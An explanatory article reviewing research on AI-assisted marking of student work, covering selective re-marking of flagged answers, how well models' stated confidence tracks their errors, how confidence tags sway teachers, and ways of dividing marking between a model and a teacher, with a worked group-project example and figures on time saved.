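In the invented example, flagging the 25 most varied scripts gives at best 24/(24 + 13 + 8), or 0.53. The formula gives equal weight to a missed error and an unnecessary re-mark. That may suit weekly exercises, but a department marking a final exam would probably accept more re-marking to miss fewer errors.

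On the other four assignments, Korthals and colleagues used the median threshold, 0.7. They tried three small OpenAI models separately and then pooled the models' scores. With re-marking, the pooled system gave the correct score to about 93% of answers, compared with 91% to 95% for the human graders. The single models reached only 78% to 89% because they were often consistently wrong, so a threshold that suited the pooled scores let too many of their errors through.

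Re-marking helped most with the worst errors. Without it, the pooled system gave one student an assignment grade 3.2 points below the lowest human grade, on a ten-point scale. After re-marking, no assignment grade was more than 0.4 points outside the range of the human grades. Selective re-marking typically saved 26% to 58% of the graders' time. Single models sometimes saved more than 80%, but partly because they failed to flag their errors.

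These results probably overstate how well the procedure works, because the re-marking was simulated. When the system flagged an answer, the researchers substituted a score that one of the human graders had already given. That grader had not seen the model's score, so the test leaves out anchoring. The graders' scores also helped to define the correct ones. If three graders gave three different scores, all three counted as correct.

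### Could better models make review unnecessary?

Korthals and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and two weaker models, Codestral and Llama 3.3. Each model marked every answer seven times. The table compares the resulting course grades with the range of human grades for each student.

| Procedure | Grades within the human range | Largest distance outside it | Marking time saved |
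|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 74% | 0.5 | All |
| GPT-5, with re-marking | 87% | 0.5 | About 93% |
| Three models pooled, no re-marking | 24% | 0.9 | All |
| Three models pooled, with re-marking | 96% | 0.3 | About 40% |

The researchers suggest that large reasoning models like GPT-5 might remove the need for human review entirely. That is reasonable for this course, because a single run of GPT-5 gave no student a grade more than half a point outside the human range, and stronger models have appeared since.

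But that run still put 12 of the 46 students outside a generous range, from the harshest human grade to the most lenient. The researchers had also rewritten some rubrics to prevent mistakes an earlier model had made. Most importantly, GPT-5 had few answers flagged because its scores hardly varied, whether they were right or wrong. A short list of flagged answers can therefore mean that a model makes few errors or that it makes the same ones every time.

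Steady marks can be misleading, as the psychology assignments show. When Corsi and colleagues had Gemini re-mark 165 of them, the degree class changed between runs on only one. A rule that flagged changes of class would have sent a lecturer only that assignment. But in the main test, Gemini's degree class differed from the official one 56% of the time. Noise in the official marks explains some of those differences, but there are far too many for it to explain them all. The repeated runs used a temperature of 0, and a higher setting would give them a better chance of revealing doubtful marks.

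Disagreement between different models can reveal errors that one model repeats. In the programming course, the weaker models lowered the accuracy of the pooled scores, but their disagreement with GPT-5 helped to show where GPT-5 was wrong. Using this disagreement required much more re-marking. Comparing models works only if they make different mistakes, and the three that marked the psychology assignments mostly made the same ones.

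### Asking the model how sure it is

Corsi and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence in each mark from 0 to 100, which would be an easier way to choose work for re-marking, but they found the ratings uninformative. Claude's ratings averaged 60, GPT's 77 and Gemini's 88, and each model gave its most common rating in 39% to 56% of its responses. Claude's ratings had no relation to the size of its errors, while for GPT and Gemini, higher ratings went with slightly larger errors. If a university had re-marked everything rated below 70, it would have re-marked nearly all of the assignments Claude marked and none of those Gemini marked, although the two models' average errors in the main test were almost the same.

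Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about stated confidence. They had seven open models decide, yes or no, whether answers in chemistry, electronics and school science met a criterion. They compared stated confidence with agreement among five runs and with the probability the model had assigned to the word "yes" or "no".

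Their main test was *calibration*, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 marks with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17 percentage points for stated confidence, 23 for agreement between runs and 24 for word probability. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of decisions, but the models' average accuracy on each subject was only 69% to 78%.

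Selective review works only if the model is less confident in its wrong marks than in its right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a teacher find the wrong marks. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared a right mark with a wrong one, even the best-calibrated model gave the wrong mark lower confidence only about two-thirds of the time. Guessing would identify the wrong mark half the time.

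To keep the error rate among unreviewed marks to 5%, a teacher using the best systems could leave only about 11% to 20% of the marks unreviewed. The teacher would still have to mark at least four answers in five.

Systems that learn from human-marked answers can do better. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) combined several of the model's confidence signals with a measure of how ambiguous each answer was. To measure ambiguity, the researchers grouped similar answers and checked whether people had marked the answers in each group the same way. If people had accepted half of a group and rejected the other half, a new answer similar to those was probably hard to mark. The system used about 450 human-marked science answers to learn how to combine these signals.

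The model marked 70% of the remaining answers correctly. Setting aside the 40% with the lowest combined confidence raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%. For every 100 answers, a teacher who re-marked those 40 could correct about 24 of the roughly 30 wrong marks, leaving about 6 among the other 60.

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, trained a model on past exams and had it accept only the marks it was most confident about. Across three sets of short answers, it accepted 35% to 65% of its marks, and these agreed with the human marks at a QWK of at least 0.80. Its raw confidence had been close to 99% even for wrong marks. The researchers lowered this by dividing the model's internal scores by a constant, which for a yes-or-no mark might turn 99% into 91%. The adjusted figure better reflects how often the model is right, but yes-or-no marks stay in the same order of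 confidence, so the teacher would still see the same answers first.

The system also learns from teachers' corrections. But it sends teachers only the answers it is unsure how to grade, so they don't correct the grades it gets wrong with high confidence.

### How a confidence tag changes what teachers accept

A confidence rating can also change how carefully a teacher checks. In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) studied this with TC-MAG, a system that divides the marking of primary-school maths among several copies of a model, here OpenAI's o3. One copy finds the relevant marking guidelines, another writes a rubric and two mark the answer separately. If the two markers differ on any criterion, even when their totals match, another copy chooses between them. A final copy checks the work and labels the mark "high" or "low" confidence.

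The researchers tested TC-MAG on 2,000 typed answers from Singapore. Teachers had marked the answers blind, and a senior teacher had verified the marks that counted as correct. The table compares TC-MAG with teachers who had marked the same answers as part of their normal work.

| Marks available | TC-MAG's agreement with correct marks (QWK) | Teachers' agreement (QWK) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
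| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The difference was significant only for questions worth three or four marks. On the four-mark questions, teachers gave some credit to 60% of the answers that deserved none. The researchers suggest that those teachers may have applied the rubric differently. If so, the gap is partly due to different marking conventions rather than carelessness. The model itself also accounts for much of the system's success. On questions worth two to four marks, o3 reached 0.92 when simply told to reason before marking, compared with 0.94 for the full system.

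Even this elaborate checking misses consistent errors, because both markers use the same rubric and can easily agree on the wrong mark if the rubric is faulty. In TC-MAG, 37% of errors came from rubrics that divided the marks wrongly.

In a second study, 14 teachers marked 32 answers under time pressure. They could mark each answer themselves or look at TC-MAG's mark, which came with a confidence tag and either the full marking steps or a short summary. If they looked, they could accept the mark or change it. The last two columns cover only the answers for which teachers chose to see TC-MAG's mark.

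| Explanation | Confidence tag | AI marks accepted | Wrong AI marks changed | Right AI marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full steps | High | 84% | 57% | 95% |
| Full steps | Low | 48% | 62% | 86% |
| Summary | High | 73% | 64% | 87% |
| Summary | Low | 38% | 69% | 64% |

A low-confidence tag made teachers much less willing to accept a mark, as it should. Seeing the full steps made them more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. With full steps and a high-confidence tag, they left 43% of the wrong marks unchanged. Some teachers reasoned that if the AI used the right rubric, its mark was probably right too.

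Whether review helps overall also depends on how many right marks teachers change. Suppose that 10 of 100 high-confidence marks are wrong and that teachers behave as they did in the study. With full steps, they fix about 6 errors at best but wrongly change 4 or 5 right marks, leaving about 9 wrong. With summaries, they wrongly change about 12 and leave about 15 wrong, more than the original 10. If 50 of 100 low-confidence marks are wrong instead, review with full steps cuts the errors to about 26. This is a good reason to concentrate teachers' effort on low-confidence marks, provided the confidence tag is reliable.

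The percentages come from only 14 teachers, though, and some of the "spoiled" marks may have been reasonable but differed from the company's guidelines. The company, a Singapore education business called Geniebook, funded the research, supplied the answers and employed all 14 teachers. Two of the three authors work there. The full set of answers and the exact prompts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

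### Random samples and grade boundaries

Selective review needs two further checks, because an AI can give the same mark every time, report high confidence in it, and still be wrong. The first is for the teacher to re-mark work close to a grade boundary, where even a small error can change the grade.

However, boundary checks miss many of the largest errors. If a model marks a clear First down to 64, a teacher who re-marks only work within three points of a boundary will not catch the error.

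The other check is to re-mark a random sample of the unflagged scripts. In the invented example, at least 8 of the 75 unflagged scripts have the wrong mark. If the teacher re-marks 15 of them at random, they have about an 85% chance of finding at least one wrong mark, but on average the sample contains fewer than two. The sample is mainly useful for showing the teacher that the unflagged marks aren't reliable.

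Even if a teacher re-marks 30 unflagged scripts from a large exam and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. After 100 scripts without an error, it could still be about 3%. The teacher should mark the sample before seeing the model's marks, because seeing them first may sway the teacher's judgment and hide errors.

Teachers can also use the sample to check whether flagging works equally well for all students. Korthals and colleagues saw no obvious bias in their sample, but warn that some writing styles or languages might make an answer more or less likely to be flagged. Students whose errors the system rarely flags would get less help from the teacher's review.

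When a model repeats an error, finding one instance can help a teacher find the others. In the programming course, an early rubric took off a mark if a student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote that you can't divide by 0 but used different wording, and 45% of the scores for that question were wrong. Korthals and colleagues changed the rubric to accept any explanation of the point. In later tests with different models, 14% were wrong. A teacher who finds such an error in a sample should correct the rubric and have every answer to that question marked again.

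## Dividing the work: what the model prepares and what the teacher does

Selective review splits a pile of scripts between the model and the teacher. A school can instead split the work on each script. For a single lab report, a model could:

1. collect the passages that bear on each criterion, without giving a score;
2. draft comments and leave the grade blank;
3. mark the report after the teacher has marked it, as a second marker;
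4. propose a mark for the teacher to confirm or change.

The teacher generally hands over more of the judgement further down the list. The order is rough, because a second marker's score can change the result even after the teacher has reached a view.

| What the model does | What the teacher still has to read | Errors this stops | Errors it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects evidence | All the work, with the quotations as a guide | Harsh, lenient or bunched marks from the model | Missing or misread evidence |
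| Drafts comments | All the work and every comment | The same errors in marks | False or trivial comments, and a grade that follows their tone |
| Marks second | All the work, before seeing the model's mark | The teacher's slips, if the two marks differ | Errors that both make |
| Proposes a mark | All the work and the model's reasons | Only errors that the teacher notices and overrules | Wrong marks that look reasonable |

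### Evidence without a score

A lab report's argument may depend on a graph, a table and an equation. Software that extracts the contents of a PDF can lose a minus sign, a unit or an axis label before the model judges anything. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (Abreu, Stari and Martí, 2026) therefore distinguishes between evidence in the report and evidence that reaches the model. Its advice draws on *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics* (2026), in which GPT-5.4's scores averaged about 8% lower than the instructors' (7.91 against 8.63). Some of the model's confident judgements relied on text or figures that the extraction had damaged.

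Abreu and colleagues recommend telling the model to quote the report to support each judgement, and to state when it can't verify something. This helps when the model can't read a graph at all, but not when a minus sign is lost and the equation still looks plausible. They also rank the criteria by how much checking each needs. A teacher may accept the model's comments on a report's objectives after a general look, but should check formulas, diagrams, units, calculations and uncertainties by hand. Their procedure also asks the model for scores, but a teacher who doesn't want them can leave that request out of the prompt.

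A teacher can easily catch a wrong quotation by looking it up, but an omission is much harder to notice. If the model lists three passages about measurement error and misses a fourth in a figure caption, a teacher who reads only those three will mark the student too low.

The list can still save some searching. Before the FeedbackWriter trial, Lu and colleagues watched five teaching assistants comment on economics essays. The assistants read each essay once for its overall flow, then skimmed it again for each rubric item, and some discovered during the sessions that they had overlooked mistakes or points that deserved credit. In the trial, assistants moved the model's highlighting only 11 times in 703 essays, but they saw little reason to correct it once they had found the passage they needed, so the low count doesn't show that the highlighting was accurate.

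### Comments without a grade

Schoolteachers who tried an AI grading tool generally preferred its comments to its scores. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 teachers in Washington State who used the tool in 33 classrooms, where students submitted 936 pieces of work. One teacher set an assessment out of 10, but the tool scored some students out of 20. Other teachers saw students lose points for things that weren't in the rubric.

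The comments were far from reliable, though. Among the 13 teachers who returned a survey, 57% found them clear and useful to teachers, students or both. Another 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% found them incorrect or misleading. A teacher who uses the drafts therefore has to check each one against the student's work.

If the model leaves the grade blank, the teacher doesn't see a number from it, but its comments can still suggest one. Five enthusiastic comments might make a 58 seem too harsh. A teacher can avoid this by deciding the grade before reading the model's draft comments.

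False praise is the error teachers are most likely to miss. Assistants in the Michigan trial preferred a model that was too strict, because wrong criticism made them look at the essay again, while wrong praise gave them no reason to.

### The teacher first, the model second

The Michigan assistants also said they judged each rubric item themselves, then used the model's judgement as a second opinion. When the two differed, they reread the highlighted passage and the text around it. Working in this order protected trainee teachers from misleading advice in Yan's experiment.

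Using a model as a second marker saves no time on the first marking, but it may save a colleague from second-marking every script. Yeadon and colleagues include second marking and detecting odd results among the possible uses of a model, provided people can mark the task reliably. On their physics essays, the models' rankings had almost no relation to the human ones, so a teacher would learn very little from a disagreement with the model.

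The teacher also needs a rule for which disagreements to investigate. A fixed gap works badly if the model bunches its marks, so it is better to compare the model's mark with what it usually gives work of that standard. On the line fitted to the psychology assignments, the models give about 64 to work that a lecturer marks at 75, and about 60 to work that a lecturer marks at 62. A department that investigated every gap of ten marks or more would check an essay marked 75 by the lecturer and 64 by the model, although 64 is what the models usually give such work. It would ignore an essay marked 62 by the lecturer and 53 by the model, although 53 is seven marks below the usual figure.

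### A proposed mark: maths tests in Brussels

Asking the teacher only to confirm a mark could save the most time, but it also relies most on the teacher's check. According to *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), such a system should make every score traceable to the rubric and flag uncertain or inconsistent cases, and the instructor should remain responsible for the grade.

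Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, used a system of this kind in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Students sat six ten-minute tests, each with two handwritten exercises. All the tests together could add at most one point to an exam grade out of 20, so one wrong mark did little harm. The marking went as follows:

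1. Staff write a full solution and a grading key that divides the marks among small steps.
2. Software scans the sheets, cuts out each answer and removes identifying details. A person checks that each sheet belongs to the right student.
3. GPT-5.1 marks each answer five times, using the question, the solution, the key and the image.
4. The software takes the highest of the five scores as the provisional mark and flags answers on which the scores disagree.
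5. A grader looks at the answer, the five scores and the model's reasoning, then accepts or overrules the provisional mark.

The grading key mattered most. An early version gave four points out of ten for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. Splitting the marks into steps worth two or three points each limited the grading error a single misreading could cause.

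The automatic flags were less useful, because the researchers found no threshold that separated harmless variation from real errors. In about 3% of comparisons, the gap between a grader and the model was larger than any gap between two graders. Those errors were found because a person looked at every answer.

The study can't show how many errors the graders missed, since an error that a grader accepts looks like agreement. There were also signs that graders anchored on the model's marks. When they could see the model's mark, the typical gap between their mark and the model's shrank, but the average gap, which large errors affect more, hardly changed. Better evidence for the model is that graders who marked without seeing its scores disagreed with it about as much as they disagreed with each other.

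Taking the highest of five scores protects students from an accidental low mark, but it makes the remaining errors more generous. The Michigan assistants found generous errors harder to spot, and teachers in the Greek experiment corrected them least. On most questions, the middle score agreed slightly better with the graders than the highest did. Generosity is reasonable in tests worth so little, but the middle score would be safer in a final exam.

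### Project reports with CoGrader

A project report has no worked solution to mark against, so the teacher has to supply the standard in another way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoGrader*, built a system that takes it from reports the instructor has already judged:

1. **Agree the criteria.** GPT-4o suggests criteria from the project instructions. The instructor chooses among them, adds others, and labels each one "Auto Grade" or "Score Reference". On "Auto Grade" criteria, such as whether the report covers the required content, the instructor may rely on the model entirely. The rest need the instructor's judgement.
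2. **Get reference scores.** The model scores every report on each criterion and quotes passages in support.
3. **Choose benchmarks.** The instructor reads some reports, corrects their scores, and picks a strong one and a weak one as fixed points of comparison.
4. **Re-mark.** The model scores the reports again by comparing them with the two benchmarks.
5. **Edit the scores and comments.** The instructor makes changes, and the model assembles the feedback. It puts the instructor's own comments first and uses unedited AI comments only to fill gaps.

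In the researchers' example, a lecturer with more than 20 reports reviews about a third of them before choosing the benchmarks. The lecturer can then compare the remaining scores on charts, which makes it easy to finish without reading every report closely. A misjudged benchmark can also distort the other scores, because the model measures every other report against it. For example, the lecturer might overrate the strong benchmark because it looks attractive.

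In a small evaluation of CoGrader, four lecturers or professors and eight doctoral students, all from one university, each marked the same five reports from a master's course in data visualisation. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the original marks, which is the value you would get if two neighbouring reports in the ranking of five were swapped. One report that had originally earned a B− received grades from C to A−. Nobody marked the reports without CoGrader, so the evaluation doesn't show that the system made marking more accurate or consistent.

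Participants changed 64% of the model's scores and comments on the criteria that called for their judgement. Chen and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that people were thinking for themselves, but it also means that most of those drafts weren't good enough to leave alone. Participants rated the reliability of the first scores at 4.9 out of 7 and of the re-marked scores at 6.1. The system couldn't examine code and needed improvement on visual material, which is a problem for a data visualisation course.

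### What schoolteachers asked for

The people who built these systems worked in universities. *Co-designing Large Language Model Tools for Project-Based Learning with K-12 Educators* (Ravi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, examines what schoolteachers want. The team worked with 11 American teachers who had taught through long projects, turned their ideas into sketches of a tool, and showed the sketches to the same teachers and 30 others.

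The grading sketches let teachers upload marked examples to set the standard, and required them to give their own feedback alongside the model's scores. Many teachers doubted that a model could judge creative work or physical objects fairly. Teachers disagreed about showing students instant scores. Some thought this would encourage revision, while others wanted to edit the comments first and add what they had seen in class. One online teacher didn't want AI to grade at all, because that teacher gets to know students by reading their work.

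Ravi and colleagues recommend that tools organise the evidence of students' progress and leave teachers at the centre of grading. This is closest to having the model collect evidence without giving a score. The teachers in the study had volunteered and were reacting to drawings, so the study is good evidence of what they wanted but not of what would work.

The Washington teachers, who had used a real tool, also wanted to keep the final say. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), another report on the same pilot, notes that they used the AI mainly for formative feedback. One science teacher, who thought the AI's comments were better than their own, asked a class whether AI could grade all the students' work. Every student said no. They wanted the teacher to see "their jokes and emotions", but they were happy to use AI to check work before handing it in.

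### One group project from start to finish

Suppose four 15-year-olds investigate food waste in their school canteen. They submit a 2,000-word report, 12 slides and a six-minute video, and the project counts towards the school's own end-of-year grade. Their teacher, Maya, uses a model to collect evidence, act as second marker and draft comments.

1. Maya *decides* the criteria: 30 marks for investigation, 30 for analysis, 20 for communication and 20 for each student's contribution. She tells the class what the model will do.
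2. During the project, she *reads* drafts and notes who is doing what.
3. Software removes the students' names, transcribes the video and turns the slides into images. The model lists evidence for the first three criteria, with page numbers, slide numbers and times. The list marks the chart on slide 7 as unreadable.
4. Maya *reads* the report and slides and watches the video. The chart on slide 7 shows that waste rose in the third week, although the report claims that it fell every week.
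5. She *decides* on 20 for investigation, 15 for analysis and 14 for communication, and writes down her reasons.
6. The model, which hasn't received her marks, gives 24 for investigation and 22 for analysis. Maya *reads* its reasons. One is an interview with the canteen manager, late in the video, which she had forgotten. She *decides* to raise investigation to 22. The model's mark for analysis depends on the claim that slide 7 contradicts, so she keeps her 15.
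7. She talks to each student for three minutes, then *decides* the marks for individual contributions. The model takes no part in this.
8. The model drafts comments from her reasons. She *reads* them, deletes two and adds a question about slide 7.
9. She *signs* the final marks, and the system stores them with her changes and reasons.

Maya spends 17 minutes reading and watching, 6 deciding and 12 on the conversations. Checking the model's evidence and marks takes another 7 minutes and its comments take 5, for a total of 47. Without the model, she would have spent those last 12 minutes writing comments, so she saves no time. But the group gets two marks that it earned and she would have missed. If she had simply confirmed the model's marks for investigation and analysis, she would have finished much sooner, but the group would have received nine marks too many.

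### How much time does it save?

The figures for Maya are invented, but the time savings researchers have measured are also modest. Three more papers give figures on time. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports an experiment in which teaching assistants could use AI-drafted feedback, and *Pensieve Grader* (2025) and *Edhivo* (2026) describe marking tools.

| Source | Basis of the figure | Result |
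|---|---|---|
| Vanhoyweghen and colleagues | Timed marking of short maths answers | 23% less time |
| Lu and colleagues | Software logs of essay marking | No less time, but more comments |
| *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* | Timed feedback | No saving found; about 25 seconds longer for each piece of work that received feedback (95% interval −6 to 56) |
| *Pensieve Grader* | A formula | 40% to 80% less time |
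| *Edhivo* | An estimate | Over 8 hours less for 200 students |

The biggest claims of time saved come from calculations. The Pensieve formula counts no time for answers that the system marked correctly and with high confidence, but a teacher can't know which confident marks are correct without checking them. The Edhivo estimate allows two and a half minutes to check each student's work. Its saving of 8 hours for 200 students implies that marking by hand takes about five minutes per student. A teacher who needed five minutes for the check would therefore save nothing.

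The Brussels figure comes from real timings, but only six graders took part, and the 95% interval runs from 1% to 41%. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 16%. Two graders marked each question, one using the AI version first and the other using it second. The published ratios imply a saving of about 18% for those who used it first and 28% for those who used it second. The AI version was slower in two of the 12 comparisons. The timings cover only the grading, not the repeated work on the grading keys.

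Careful review can cancel out the time AI saves. A teacher who still reads everything can save time only on searching and writing, and must spend some of that time checking the model's output. If reading takes half of the marking time, no tool can save more than half of it unless the teacher reads less. Short maths answers, which a grader can check in seconds, suit AI help better than long essays with 35 rubric items.

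Poor drafts also take time to repair. Assistants in the feedback experiment mentioned proofreading and rewording them, and a maths teacher in Washington said the comments had to match what the teacher would have written: "Otherwise I have to re-do it anyway." Some of the time AI saves goes into giving more feedback. Students may benefit from that, but a school that adopts a tool to reduce its teachers' evening work could be disappointed.

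### Trials, records and appeals

A school can test an arrangement on its own students' work before using it for real. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to do this, used in a bioinformatics course. The researchers had GPT-4o mark a quarter of the written answers, which teaching assistants had also marked. They looked at every mismatch, rewrote the rubric where its wording had caused a repeated error, and ran the model again. One round was often enough, and they avoided more so as not to fit the rubric too closely to one model and one set of answers. For the same reason, the final test should use answers that were not used in the rewriting.

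*LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a way to automate part of this process. The model generates questions about the rubric for experts to answer, then uses their answers to improve the rubric before grading.

Rubrics often need rewriting because they rely on things that only the staff know. One item in the Michigan course asked for a "thorough welfare analysis". The course assistants knew from the lectures which parts that included, but a model might have accepted an answer with just one of them. The new version states exactly what the student must explain. Another item required students to explain that farmers need water to produce. The revised version also accepts an analysis of how the policy affects farmers as buyers of water.

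The trial should include very strong and very weak work, since bunched marks do the most harm at those extremes, and use the file format students will submit. Colleagues should mark the work without seeing the model's marks. They should also time everything, including the preparation, and agree beforehand what result would make them drop the tool.

Teachers can use a record of the judgements they override to see where the tool goes wrong. FeedbackWriter logs every change. On first drafts, assistants reversed an average of 4.7 of the model's judgements per essay in the first assignment and 0.7 in the second. The instructors considered the second rubric clearer and better divided, so a high count may mean the rubric needs work. A falling count is ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the teachers may have stopped checking. Teachers can find out which by marking a small sample without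 seeing the model's judgements.

A useful record includes the model's version, the prompt, the model's proposed mark, the teacher's mark and the reason for any change. Schools should be careful about who sees this record, because teachers in the MIT study worried that administrators would use data from such tools to judge them. A teacher whose manager counts changes to the model's marks also has a reason to make fewer of them.

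Students need to know about the arrangement before they submit work. In Michigan, the instructor announced the study in the first lecture and posted a written statement. Students could keep their data out of the research, but they couldn't opt out of feedback prepared with the tool. Chen and colleagues suggest also labelling each comment with who wrote it, since some students said they could tell when a teacher hadn't really written one.

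If a student appeals, someone should re-mark the work without seeing the model's mark or the original one. Good records help the first marker explain the decision. One Michigan assistant found regrade requests easier to handle because each comment was attached to the passage it was about. If Maya's students ask why their analysis got only 15 out of 30, she can show them slide 7.
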